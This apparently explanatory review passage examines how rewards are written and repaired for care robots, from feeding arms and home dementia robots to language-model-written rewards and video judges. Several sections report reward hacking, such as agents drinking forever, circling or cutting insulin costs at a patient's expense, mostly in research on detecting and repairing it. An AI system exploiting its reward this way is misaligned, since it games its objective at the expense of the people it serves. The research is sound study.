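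Fourteen people aged 19 to 32 used all three methods to teach a robot arm to hand them a marker, a cup and a spoon, and to teach a small social robot to express happiness, sadness and anger through gestures. They had five minutes with each method before rating it.

| Method | Easy to teach (0–8) | Robot adapted to me (0–8) | Overall ranking (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 5.13 | 4.48 | 0.63 |
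| CMA-ES | 4.87 | 4.69 | 0.89 |
| Combined | 5.50 | 5.18 | 1.48 |

The combined method did significantly better than both others on adaptation and overall ranking, but on ease only its lead over CMA-ES was significant. These scores measure how teaching feels to the user, which matters more in care than in most research. If a feeding robot learned this way at the table, its user would have to sit through every bad option it tried.

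Ranking can set weights only for features that vary between the options. The researchers scaled every handover to last nine seconds, so users could not ask for a slower or faster one. The features came from a neural network that had compressed recordings of the arm's joint positions, and those recordings did not include grip force or anything about the person.

Dennler and colleagues cite an exoskeleton study, Zhang, Fiers and colleagues' *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Exoskeleton Assistance during Walking* (2017), which used CMA-ES to personalise assistance by minimising the energy people used in walking. Energy use can be measured without asking for the wearer's opinion, but an assistance pattern that saves energy could still feel unpleasant.

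### When the next bite should come

Researchers in robot-assisted feeding have asked users, including a few people with motor impairments, when the robot should offer a bite. In the study by Padmanabha and colleagues, 15 people without impairments tried three timing methods and ranked them without knowing which was which. One method offered a bite at fixed intervals, another whenever the mouth was open, and the third when wearable sensors predicted that the person was ready. The sensor method received 87% of first-place votes when people ate alone and 67% when they ate in company. Nine of the 15 thought it came closest to how a caregiver would decide, and according to the study, the participants with motor impairments strongly reinforced these results.

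The mouth-open method was the least popular, especially in company, where participants said it disrupted conversation. People also open their mouths to talk, so an open mouth means the spoon can move forward, but not that the person wants it to. A penalty on invalid actions would not have prevented the interruption, because moving the spoon toward an open mouth is a valid action.

A penalty for each time step would have encouraged the robot to offer a bite without waiting for the person to finish talking. At 0.1 points per step and ten steps a second, a robot that waits through a 30-second story loses 30 points, three times the 10-point bonus for the bite. When people ate in company, they also reported a stronger feeling of control when sensors timed the bites than when bites came at fixed intervals. Measures of speed and success don't capture that feeling.

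Some users want to make more of these decisions themselves. Dennler and colleagues cite research on feeding robots, *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020), as evidence that people can feel they lose agency when a robot is fully autonomous. Rainbolt and Sathanur (2026) collected users' likes, dislikes and concerns about spoon-feeding, including volume control, how the robot handles utensils and whether it carries food safely. They note that many commercial feeders allow little customisation.

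One option is to let users say what they want. *FEAST* (2025) presents a mealtime robot that its developers designed with two community researchers, after a study with care recipients. According to *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service*, users state a preference in speech or text, and a language model turns it into a change in the robot's behaviour tree, a diagram of actions and the conditions that trigger them. Users can also create their own gestures to control the robot. Because these requests change a program rather than a reward, nobody has to express "wait until I've finished talking" as a number of points. Users can also raise a concern that the developers never listed, which they can't do by pushing the robot. The robot still needs the sensors and actions required to carry out the request.

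### Charging for interventions

A person who takes over from a robot shows it what to do and also signals that its last few actions were wrong. Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, use both kinds of information. An operator watches an industrial arm practise inserting pegs, lids and cables, and takes over when its motion seems likely to cause failure or damage. The arm learns from the operator's movements. It also loses

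0.05 × 0.6ⁱ

for each of the last three steps before the takeover, with i = 0 for the last step, 1 for the one before and 2 for the one before that. The three charges are 0.05, 0.03 and 0.018, or 0.098 in all.

Only the first two interventions in an episode are penalized, so the total penalty is capped at 0.196 and a robot that needs ten interventions loses no more than one that needs two. Success earns 10 points and failure loses 2. The cap keeps a successful attempt with many interventions from scoring badly, but with penalties this small, even without a cap it would take about 100 interventions to cancel the success reward before discounting. The cap would matter much more if each penalty were several points.

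The penalty clearly improved training. On the easiest task, the full method reached 100% success in eight minutes. Without the penalty, the arm had reached only 92% when the researchers stopped training after 30 minutes, and it needed help throughout. Without copying the operator's actions, the arm reached 20%, so copying the operator helped more than the penalty did.

The penalty for needing help is very low. Training discounts rewards by 3% per step, at seven steps a second. When the robot is within two seconds of success, one extra step reduces the discounted reward by more than the maximum penalty for interventions. This may be fine in a factory, where the operator's job is to watch, but a robot helping with a meal would need a much higher penalty.

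A higher price would not solve the main problem, which is that an intervention depends on the person as well as the robot. In the earlier feeding example, without a contact penalty, the careful feed returns 4 and the quick feed, which always hits the woman's lip, returns 6. Now charge the arm 4 points whenever she stops it, after which it finishes the feed. If she stops it after a share s of the hits, the quick feed returns

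6 − 4s

The careful feed scores higher than the quick feed only if she objects to more than half of the hits. If she objects to nine in ten at breakfast, the quick feed scores 2.4 and the arm learns to be careful. If she is tired by dinner and objects to only one in ten, the quick feed scores 5.6 and the arm learns to rush.

She might also stay silent because she trusts the robot and assumes the hit was unavoidable, or because she cannot reach the button. The record is the same in all three cases, and a program that penalizes only interventions treats it as approval. Such a program also favours movements too quick for her to interrupt, such as a sudden jab, because they incur no penalty.

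A user who reacts slowly can also penalize the wrong action. A penalty applied to the last three steps, at seven steps a second, reaches back only about 0.4 seconds. If she takes two seconds to press the switch after a jab, the penalty misses the jab and falls on whatever the arm did afterwards, which may have been withdrawing the spoon. The arm would then learn not to withdraw it.

A designer could lengthen the window to match each user's reaction time, and could treat silence as missing information unless the user has recently shown that she can object. If s, the probability that the user objects, is known, dividing the penalty by it restores the intended penalty on average. At s = 0.25, a penalty of 16 has the same effect as a penalty of 4 with a user who always objects. This correction is impossible when s = 0, so for someone who cannot intervene at all, the information has to come from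 a force sensor, a carer or a question she can answer.

### Robots in people's homes

Few robots stay in a home long enough to show what people come to want from them. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) notes that most research on sharing control with a robot takes place in laboratories or similar settings, where failures do little harm. In that study, users controlled a mobile robot at home through a wearable device that reads muscle signals. In *Independence in the Home* (2023), Henry Evans, who has quadriplegia and does not speak, steered a mobile robot with head movements for seven days. He also tried a version that shared control with him. When users steer, the robot doesn't need a written reward to specify where they want to go, but any automatic assistance still involves someone's idea of a good movement.

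Feeding robots have had more testing with people who need them. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) tested a robot with nine able-bodied people and eight people whose disabilities made it hard to eat unaided, and reported that it was safe and easy to use. In *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues tested a later system outside the laboratory. Five participants and a community researcher used it to eat a meal of their choice in a cafeteria, office or conference room. The University of Washington (2025) reports that one community researcher, Jonathan Ko, then used it at home for ten meals over five days.

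ICT&health's *Robotic arm helps paraplegic patient eat independently* reports that home conditions interfered with the robot's standard functions. Ko ate in bed and in low light, among other settings. A main lesson of the study was that customisation lets users adapt a robot to the many places where they eat. Fixed reward weights would not allow this. A policy that receives the user's preferred speed as an input, like those in Assistax, could let a person change the pace without retraining, if it had trained with enough different people.

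*The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support* (O'Brien, 2026), an Associated Press story, gives the most detailed account of daily life with a care robot. It describes Brian and Brenda Marquis of New Hampshire, who live with a wheeled Stretch robot they call Robbie. Brian has dementia and a brain injury, and Brenda uses a motorised wheelchair. Robbie's help is mostly verbal. It asks Brian whether he wants to exercise, plays a workout video if he says yes, and reminds him to eat, drink and take his medicine. It prompts him to wash only after he has entered the bathroom. These prompts follow a programmed care protocol, which hangs on the couple's wall, rather than a policy trained on a reward, so Robbie's success is not evidence that reward training works in homes.

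Brian's and Brenda's comments are evidence about what a reward would need to include. Brian said that the washing prompts "just really kind of set me free almost". Brenda valued being able to leave the house. She had been paying for grocery deliveries because she was afraid to leave Brian alone for long, and now she can shop or go to a mahjong game. A reward for completed prompts would not count this benefit to her. She also could not correct the robot while she was out, so if it learned from interventions, it would receive less information because she trusted it enough to leave.

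The same kind of prompt can be unwelcome in another home. The University of New Hampshire team behind the robot ran pilots with five families, each lasting about six months. Sanborn (2025), in *UNH's Dementia Care Robot Project Enters Home Testing*, reports that one participant first wanted a daily reminder to wear suitable shoes for his walk, but later found it intrusive. He felt he already knew what to do, and the reminder was affecting his sense of independence. If he would have put the right shoes on anyway, a reward for compliance would give the robot full credit for a reminder he resented. And because he had asked for the reminder, a single round of rankings at the start would have missed his change of mind.

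Some families were also uncomfortable with video monitoring, so the team is exploring alternatives such as wearable devices. A penalty cannot easily represent this concern, because a camera is already recording before the robot chooses an action. The household decides whether to install one, and that decision limits what any reward can be based on. Without a camera, for instance, the robot may be unable to detect whether someone has taken a pill.

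*UNH's Dementia Care Robot Helping Participants Stay Independent at Home* (2026), the University of New Hampshire's own summary, reports that participants praised the robot's reliability and ease of use and said it reduced the stress of caregiving, but it gives no figures. The researchers planned to follow the pilots with a larger randomised trial using standard protocols. These would make the homes easier to compare, but in the pilots the team had adapted the robot to each family, and participants may have liked it partly because someone changed it when they asked.

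## How engineers and language models write rewards

Before a user can correct a robot, someone has to write its first reward. Engineers usually do this by trial and error. They choose terms and weights, train the robot, watch what it does and change the weights. In the 2023 paper *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues reported that 92% of 24 experienced practitioners had designed their latest reward this way. They then watched 30 people design a reward by trial and error.

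### Thirty designers and a hungry agent

The task, called Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. On each of 200 steps, a simulated agent can move one square, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. On every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The aim is to spend as few steps as possible hungry. Each participant had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

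A correct reward was easy to write, since it only had to give 1 point for each step without hunger and nothing otherwise. Every available algorithm could learn from it. Even so, 97% of participants added shaping, and 53% submitted a reward whose best policy fell short of the real aim in at least one grid layout.

One participant reasoned aloud that it was best to be neither hungry nor thirsty, worst to be both, and better to be free of thirst than free of hunger. The numbers followed that ranking:

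| State | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1.0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1.0 |

The best policy is to drink for the whole episode and never eat. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking is hungry but not thirsty, so it earns 0.3 per step. Suppose it walks to the food instead, nine steps away in the worst layout of the smaller grid, and happens not to become thirsty on the way. It earns 2.7 on the walk and 10 from ten steps of eating, then becomes thirsty and loses 9 walking back. The trip earns 3.7 in 28 steps, while drinking for 28 steps earns 8.4, or about 4.8 if thirst interrupts one step in ten. To beat uninterrupted drinking, the agent would have to eat 17 times in a row, but it becomes thirsty after ten steps on average, including the walk.

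The participant had graded each state by itself, but training maximises the sum of rewards over time. Receiving 0.3 points in a state the agent can stay in forever adds up to more than receiving 1 point in a state it soon has to leave. Booth and colleagues heard 83% of participants reason about states in isolation, while only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. One participant who mentioned accumulation warned against a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, yet still submitted a reward of 0.5 for that state.

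Multiplying each reward by the number of steps the robot could spend collecting it would reveal the mistake. It would also show that the bonus in Assistax lets the robot collect more reward by hovering over the last unwashed spot.

The participants also fitted their rewards to the algorithm each was using. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had rejected a reward that did much better than their submission with at least one of three standard algorithms. With one of those algorithms, a reward that one participant rejected kept the agent fed for about 28 steps per training episode, while the submitted reward kept it fed for 0.2.

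Larger computer experiments showed the same sensitivity. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents performed while learning from them, then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. A laboratory that changes its learning software should therefore test its reward again. Comparisons between algorithms are also suspect if the researchers tuned the reward with only one of them, since part of an algorithm may look useful only because the reward suits it.

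These results do not show how often care robots have bad rewards. All but one of the participants were students, seven of them undergraduates, and they had one hour. An engineer who spends months on a feeding robot would notice if it failed to feed people. The test was also strict, because most of the faulty rewards failed when food and water were in opposite corners, and only a third of the layouts were like this. The grid changed at random whenever a participant trained a new agent, so someone who trained three agents had about a 30% chance of never seeing such a layout.

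A reward for care, however, is harder to write than four numbers, because its terms have different units and nobody can check it against an exact measure of what the person wants. The study is good evidence that people trained in reinforcement learning make the summing mistake, but it only weakly indicates how often that mistake remains in the reward of a robot that touches someone.

### Checking a reward on paper

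An engineer can find some faults in a reward before training. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* proposes eight checks and applies them to rewards from 19 publications, examining ten of them in detail.

| Question | What the driving rewards showed |
|---|---|
| Does the reward encourage a way of behaving, rather than an outcome, without a safe form of shaping? | 13 of 19 clearly used shaping, and none of the 8 of these examined in detail kept it separate from the real objective |
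| Does it rank two outcomes as people would? | 7 of 9 ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Does it accept only the risks people would accept? | None of 9 required safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
| Has the robot learned a loophole? | One car kept to the middle of a race track because its reward encouraged that |
| Is an outcome missing? | No count; ignoring passengers' comfort, for example, would allow jerky driving |
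| Does it count an outcome twice? | No count; penalties for collisions and for repairs, for example, both cover damage to the car |
| Did the designer tune it by watching the robot learn? | Yes, in all 8 cases where the researchers described the process |
| Did the publication give the full reward, discount factor, ending rule and step length? | 1 of 10 did |

Failing any of the first four checks means that the reward has a fault, while failing one of the others is a warning.

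The second check is easy to apply to the spoon-feeding reward. Suppose the arm earns 10 points for food in the mouth and loses 0.1 per step and 4,000 per hard contact. In one episode, the woman is in the middle of a sentence, and the arm waits 12 seconds (120 steps) for her to finish, then feeds her gently in 60 steps, for a return of 10 − 18 = −8. In another, it feeds her just as gently in 60 steps while she is still talking, for a return of 10 − 6 = 4. She would rather finish her sentence, but interrupting her scores 12 points more. A larger contact penalty would not change this difference, because neither episode includes a hard contact.

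Stopping the step cost while she talks halves the advantage of interrupting her but doesn't remove it. Waiting then returns 4, while interrupting no longer incurs any step cost and returns 10. The reward needs a separate penalty for interrupting, of more than 6 points if the step cost stops while she talks and more than 12 if it doesn't.

The third check uses the kind of calculation that set the contact penalty at 4,000, and it works for milder harms too. Suppose the arm also loses 1 point for spilling yogurt on her clothes. A careful feed never spills and returns 4. A quick feed without hard contact returns 6 if it is clean and 5 if it spills. Since 5 is more than 4, the best policy would feed quickly to save two seconds, even if every spoonful spilled. With a penalty of 20, it would feed quickly as long as no more than one quick feed in ten spilled. If the woman would accept only one in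 50, the penalty should be 2/0.02 = 100.

The driving paper suggests measuring every outcome in money to avoid choosing weights one by one. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. The paper suggests setting other values by how much people are willing to pay. This works less well for comfort at meals, because what people are willing to pay also depends on how much money they have.

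### Treating the written reward as evidence

Checks on paper find only the faults that someone thinks to look for. Another approach is to have the robot treat its written reward as a clue to what the designer wanted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced this idea in 2017 as *inverse reward design*. It assumes that a designer tends to choose a reward that produces good behaviour in the situations they have tested:

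P(written reward | intended objective, tests) ∝ exp(β × R)

Here R measures how well the behaviour produced by the written reward serves the intended objective in those tests, and β again measures how reliably the person chooses. The program works backwards from this rule to estimate the probability of each possible objective.

Suppose an engineer has tested the feeding arm only with cold yogurt, and the reward gives no weight to temperature. The arm behaves well in those tests whether the woman is indifferent to temperature or hates being burned, because cold yogurt cannot burn her. The tests therefore leave both possibilities as likely as before. Faced with hot soup, an ordinary program would treat the missing term as a weight of zero, while a cautious one would allow for the possibility that she hates being burned and let the soup cool. This works only if the robot can measure temperature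 and includes it among the things that might matter. Too much caution would also bring back the problem of an arm that does not help.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) uses the same rule to let designers write a separate reward for each test situation. This is easier than looking for one set of weights that works in every situation, as designers normally do, because a change that fixes one situation often spoils another. The program multiplies the probabilities from all the separate rewards and plans with the average of the objectives that remain plausible.

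In one study, 60 people adjusted four reward weights for a simulated Jaco arm in a household, one each for its distance from a person's head, the person's torso, a vase and a table. Another 30 people did a similar task on a grid. Across the two studies, designing a separate reward for each environment took 51.4% less time than designing one reward for all of them. It also reduced *regret*, the amount by which behaviour falls short of the best possible, by 69.8% in new environments.

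Ratner and colleagues ran follow-up studies on easier and harder grid problems, where the method took 25.7% less time and reduced regret by 43.6%. These figures are probably a better guide to what a designer could expect on an unfamiliar problem. The advantage largely disappeared when every situation involved all the relevant features, because each reward was then as hard to write as a joint one. For a feeding robot, tuning one reward for yogurt and a strong tremor and another for hot soup and a steady head should help. It should help less if every meal involves heat, tremor, spills and conversation at once.

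The participants were online workers, and the researchers showed them the path the robot should take. The studies therefore tested whether people can turn a known behaviour into reward weights. Someone writing a reward for care also has to decide what the behaviour should be.

Both methods depend on which situations the designer tests. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a program that chooses them. After each version of the reward, the program estimates which objectives are still plausible. It then searches a large set of simulated situations for the one where the designer's next revision is expected to rule out the most objectives. The designer sees how the robot behaves there and revises the reward.

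In a simplified driving task, 14 robotics experts wrote rewards for a car that had to change lanes. After four rounds, the rewards they wrote with this method led to fewer violations, such as collisions and leaving the road, than rewards they wrote after seeing random situations or the most crowded ones. Some of the most useful situations looked easy, such as a nearly empty road with two other cars where the current reward led to a crash. In others, the car had a near miss that none of the researchers' seven violation criteria would have caught.

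A simulator of meals could vary the height of the chair, the size of the tremor and the moment at which the person turns to speak. This requires a lot of computation, however, because the program has to find the robot's best behaviour for every plausible objective in every candidate situation. He and Dragan consider this impractical when finding each behaviour requires a new round of reinforcement learning.

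### Repairing a reward after training

Recognising bad behaviour is often easier than writing a formula that prevents it. *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that trains a robot for a while, then shows a person the robot's highest-scoring episodes. The person marks the stretches they dislike and can say why, for instance by naming a feature such as speed. The program generates many variations of each marked stretch, keeping the named feature fixed and changing everything else. A neural network learns from these variations to predict how often the person would object, and its prediction becomes a penalty in the next round of training.

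In one example from Gajcin and colleagues, an agent has to reach a goal on a grid. It earns 1 point for arriving and loses 1 for each step forward, but none for turning. Reaching a goal four squares away means a net loss of about 3 points, so the agent turns on the spot forever. A person can mark a run of four turns as unwanted without knowing what is wrong with the reward formula. They report that their method corrected the reward in this task and in simulated motorway driving and stock ordering, though a program, not a person, supplied the feedback.

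The method can add a concern that the original reward left out, but only if the recorded data captures it. The woman could mark the moment when the spoon pressed on her gum and name force as the reason. If the robot had no force sensor, there would be no force data to base a penalty on.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, ask only for comparisons. Their program trains a policy on the written reward and collects episodes from it. It also collects episodes from a reference policy, which here may be an older controller or a mediocre imitation of human experts. A person chooses the better episode in each pair, and the program learns a correction g, so that

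new reward = written reward + g

Training then starts again with the new reward, and the cycle repeats.

Many corrections would fit the same choices, so the program follows two rules. First, g should stay near zero when the written reward already ranks a pair correctly. Second, when the ranking is wrong, g should lower the reward for the worse episode and leave the better episode's reward unchanged. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose the second rule because reward hacking usually comes from rewarding something too generously. They relax both rules as comparisons accumulate, in case the written reward has some other fault.

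In the earlier example with a contact penalty of 1, the quick feed that hits the woman's lip returned 5 and the careful feed returned 4. If the reference is a hand-programmed arm that feeds carefully, she will choose its episodes, and the program then has to take more than 1 point off the quick feed. At first, her choices don't show whether she objected to the contact or to the speed, so the program could spread the deduction over both. Comparing a quick feed that hits her lip with one that doesn't would separate the effect of contact from that of speed.

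The researchers tested the method on simulated pandemic policy, motorway traffic, tomato watering and insulin dosing. In the insulin task, which is the closest to care, the written reward put too much weight on the cost of treatment, and the policy trained on it reduced spending at the expense of the patient's health. In all four tasks, the repaired rewards eventually matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from comparisons alone, and usually needed fewer comparisons. The repaired rewards also produced better policies than the reference policy, so the method does not need a good reference policy.

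For insulin, though, very long training on the repaired reward made the results worse, which suggests that some exploitable error remained. The comparisons came from a program that knew the true objective and made occasional random errors. A tired patient, or one who cannot tell two meals apart, would make other kinds of errors.

### Rewards written by language models

Language models can also write the reward as code. Eureka (Ma et al., 2024) made this approach well known. A language model wrote hundreds of candidate rewards, robots trained on them in simulation, and an evolutionary search refined the best-scoring ones.

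In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) first had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, write rewards for nine grid puzzles and four simulated bodies. In one puzzle, an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It succeeded in 2.3% of episodes without shaping, 58.3% with the model's first reward and 100% with a reward written by a person. The 58.3% is an average over the model's first rewards, some of which worked almost perfectly and others hardly at all.

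The researchers found two common faults. In *reward flooding*, small rewards at every step add up and outweigh the reward for finishing. One generated reward gave 0.02 points for each step forward, and the agent walked in circles and solved the puzzle about 5% of the time. Booth and colleagues' participants made the same summing mistake. In the other fault, the generated reward didn't match the simulator, for instance because it mixed up the numbers that stand for different actions. Some tasks also didn't need shaping. When the agent had to cross a room with lava in it, it succeeded 64.4% of the time without shaping and 38.2% with the model's first reward.

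The researchers then let the model revise its rewards up to three times. After each short training run, a program reported the success rate and any suspected faults. Success on the key puzzle rose to 97.6%. On a harder puzzle with a corridor, it rose from 31.2% to 86.7%, compared with 29.2% for the human-written reward.

Much of that gain may have come from better instructions, because the revision prompts also listed common faults. In a stricter comparison, the first attempt received the same list and a full description of the simulator. Each figure below is the success rate over ten training runs:

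| Model | Puzzle | First reward | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Key | 79.2% | 94.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Corridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Key | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Corridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Key | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Corridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the results varied so much that ten runs could easily fail to show a real benefit. Better instructions greatly improved the first rewards, and Opus 5 did better than Haiku on both puzzles. An engineer who asks a model for a reward should therefore describe the robot's sensors and actions in full and include a warning about flooding.

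Automatic feedback can also make a reward worse. The program flagged possible reward hacking whenever the average reward was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20%. Two of the simulated bodies had to run or hop, and these tasks had no recorded successes, so the warning appeared every time. In response, the model removed parts of the reward that had been working.

None of these tasks involves touching a person, so the results cannot show whether a model would write a reward that limits force or discomfort. They do show how an omission could go unnoticed. An arm that hits the woman's lip with every spoonful but always delivers the yogurt has a success rate of 100%, and the program would raise no warning. A search like Eureka's could even remove a force penalty the model had included. If the search scores candidates only by completed feeds, and gentle feeding completes fewer, the candidates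 without the penalty will win. The measure used to select rewards therefore has to include force, and a person still has to decide how much is acceptable.

### Models that watch the robot and score it

A vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, can replace part of the reward formula by scoring a video of the robot. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 such models on 2,831 videos of real robots. Given the instruction and the video, each model scored the result from 1 (no progress) to 5 (perfect). The study compared these scores with reference scores that people had checked.

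The researchers also trained two judges. Existing video collections contain mostly successes, so the researchers created failures by cutting some videos short and pairing others with an instruction that the robot had not carried out. The larger judge had an average error of 0.67 points, the lowest of the 22. The average error was 0.69 for GPT-5 mini, 0.81 for GPT-5 and 0.91 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robotics. These three models date from 2025, and newer ones may be more accurate. Accuracy also varied with the robot and the scene. GPT-5's average error was 0.28 on one set of videos and 1.37 on another.

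Lee and colleagues then used the scores as rewards for a real robot arm, which practised two tasks it could rarely do at the start. Each success rate comes from 20 attempts:

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| The researchers' larger judge | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

A gap of about a quarter of a point in the judges' average error coincided with a large difference in what the robot learned. In simulation, more accurate judges also tended to produce better robots, with a correlation of 0.83.

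For care, the scoring rules are a bigger problem than the average error. They cover only the final state in the video. If the yogurt is in the woman's mouth and the spoon is back at the bowl, the robot scores a 5, even if the spoon hit her teeth. The failure examples the researchers created are all unfinished tasks or instructions not followed, so a judge does not learn from them to mark down a completed task because the robot was rough.

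Better scoring rules could cover visible events such as a spill, a flinch or an interrupted sentence. Force is harder to score from video, because a press of 5 newtons and one of 20 may look almost the same on camera. A feeding robot with a video judge would still need a force sensor, a penalty based on the sensor's readings and someone to choose the penalty's weight.
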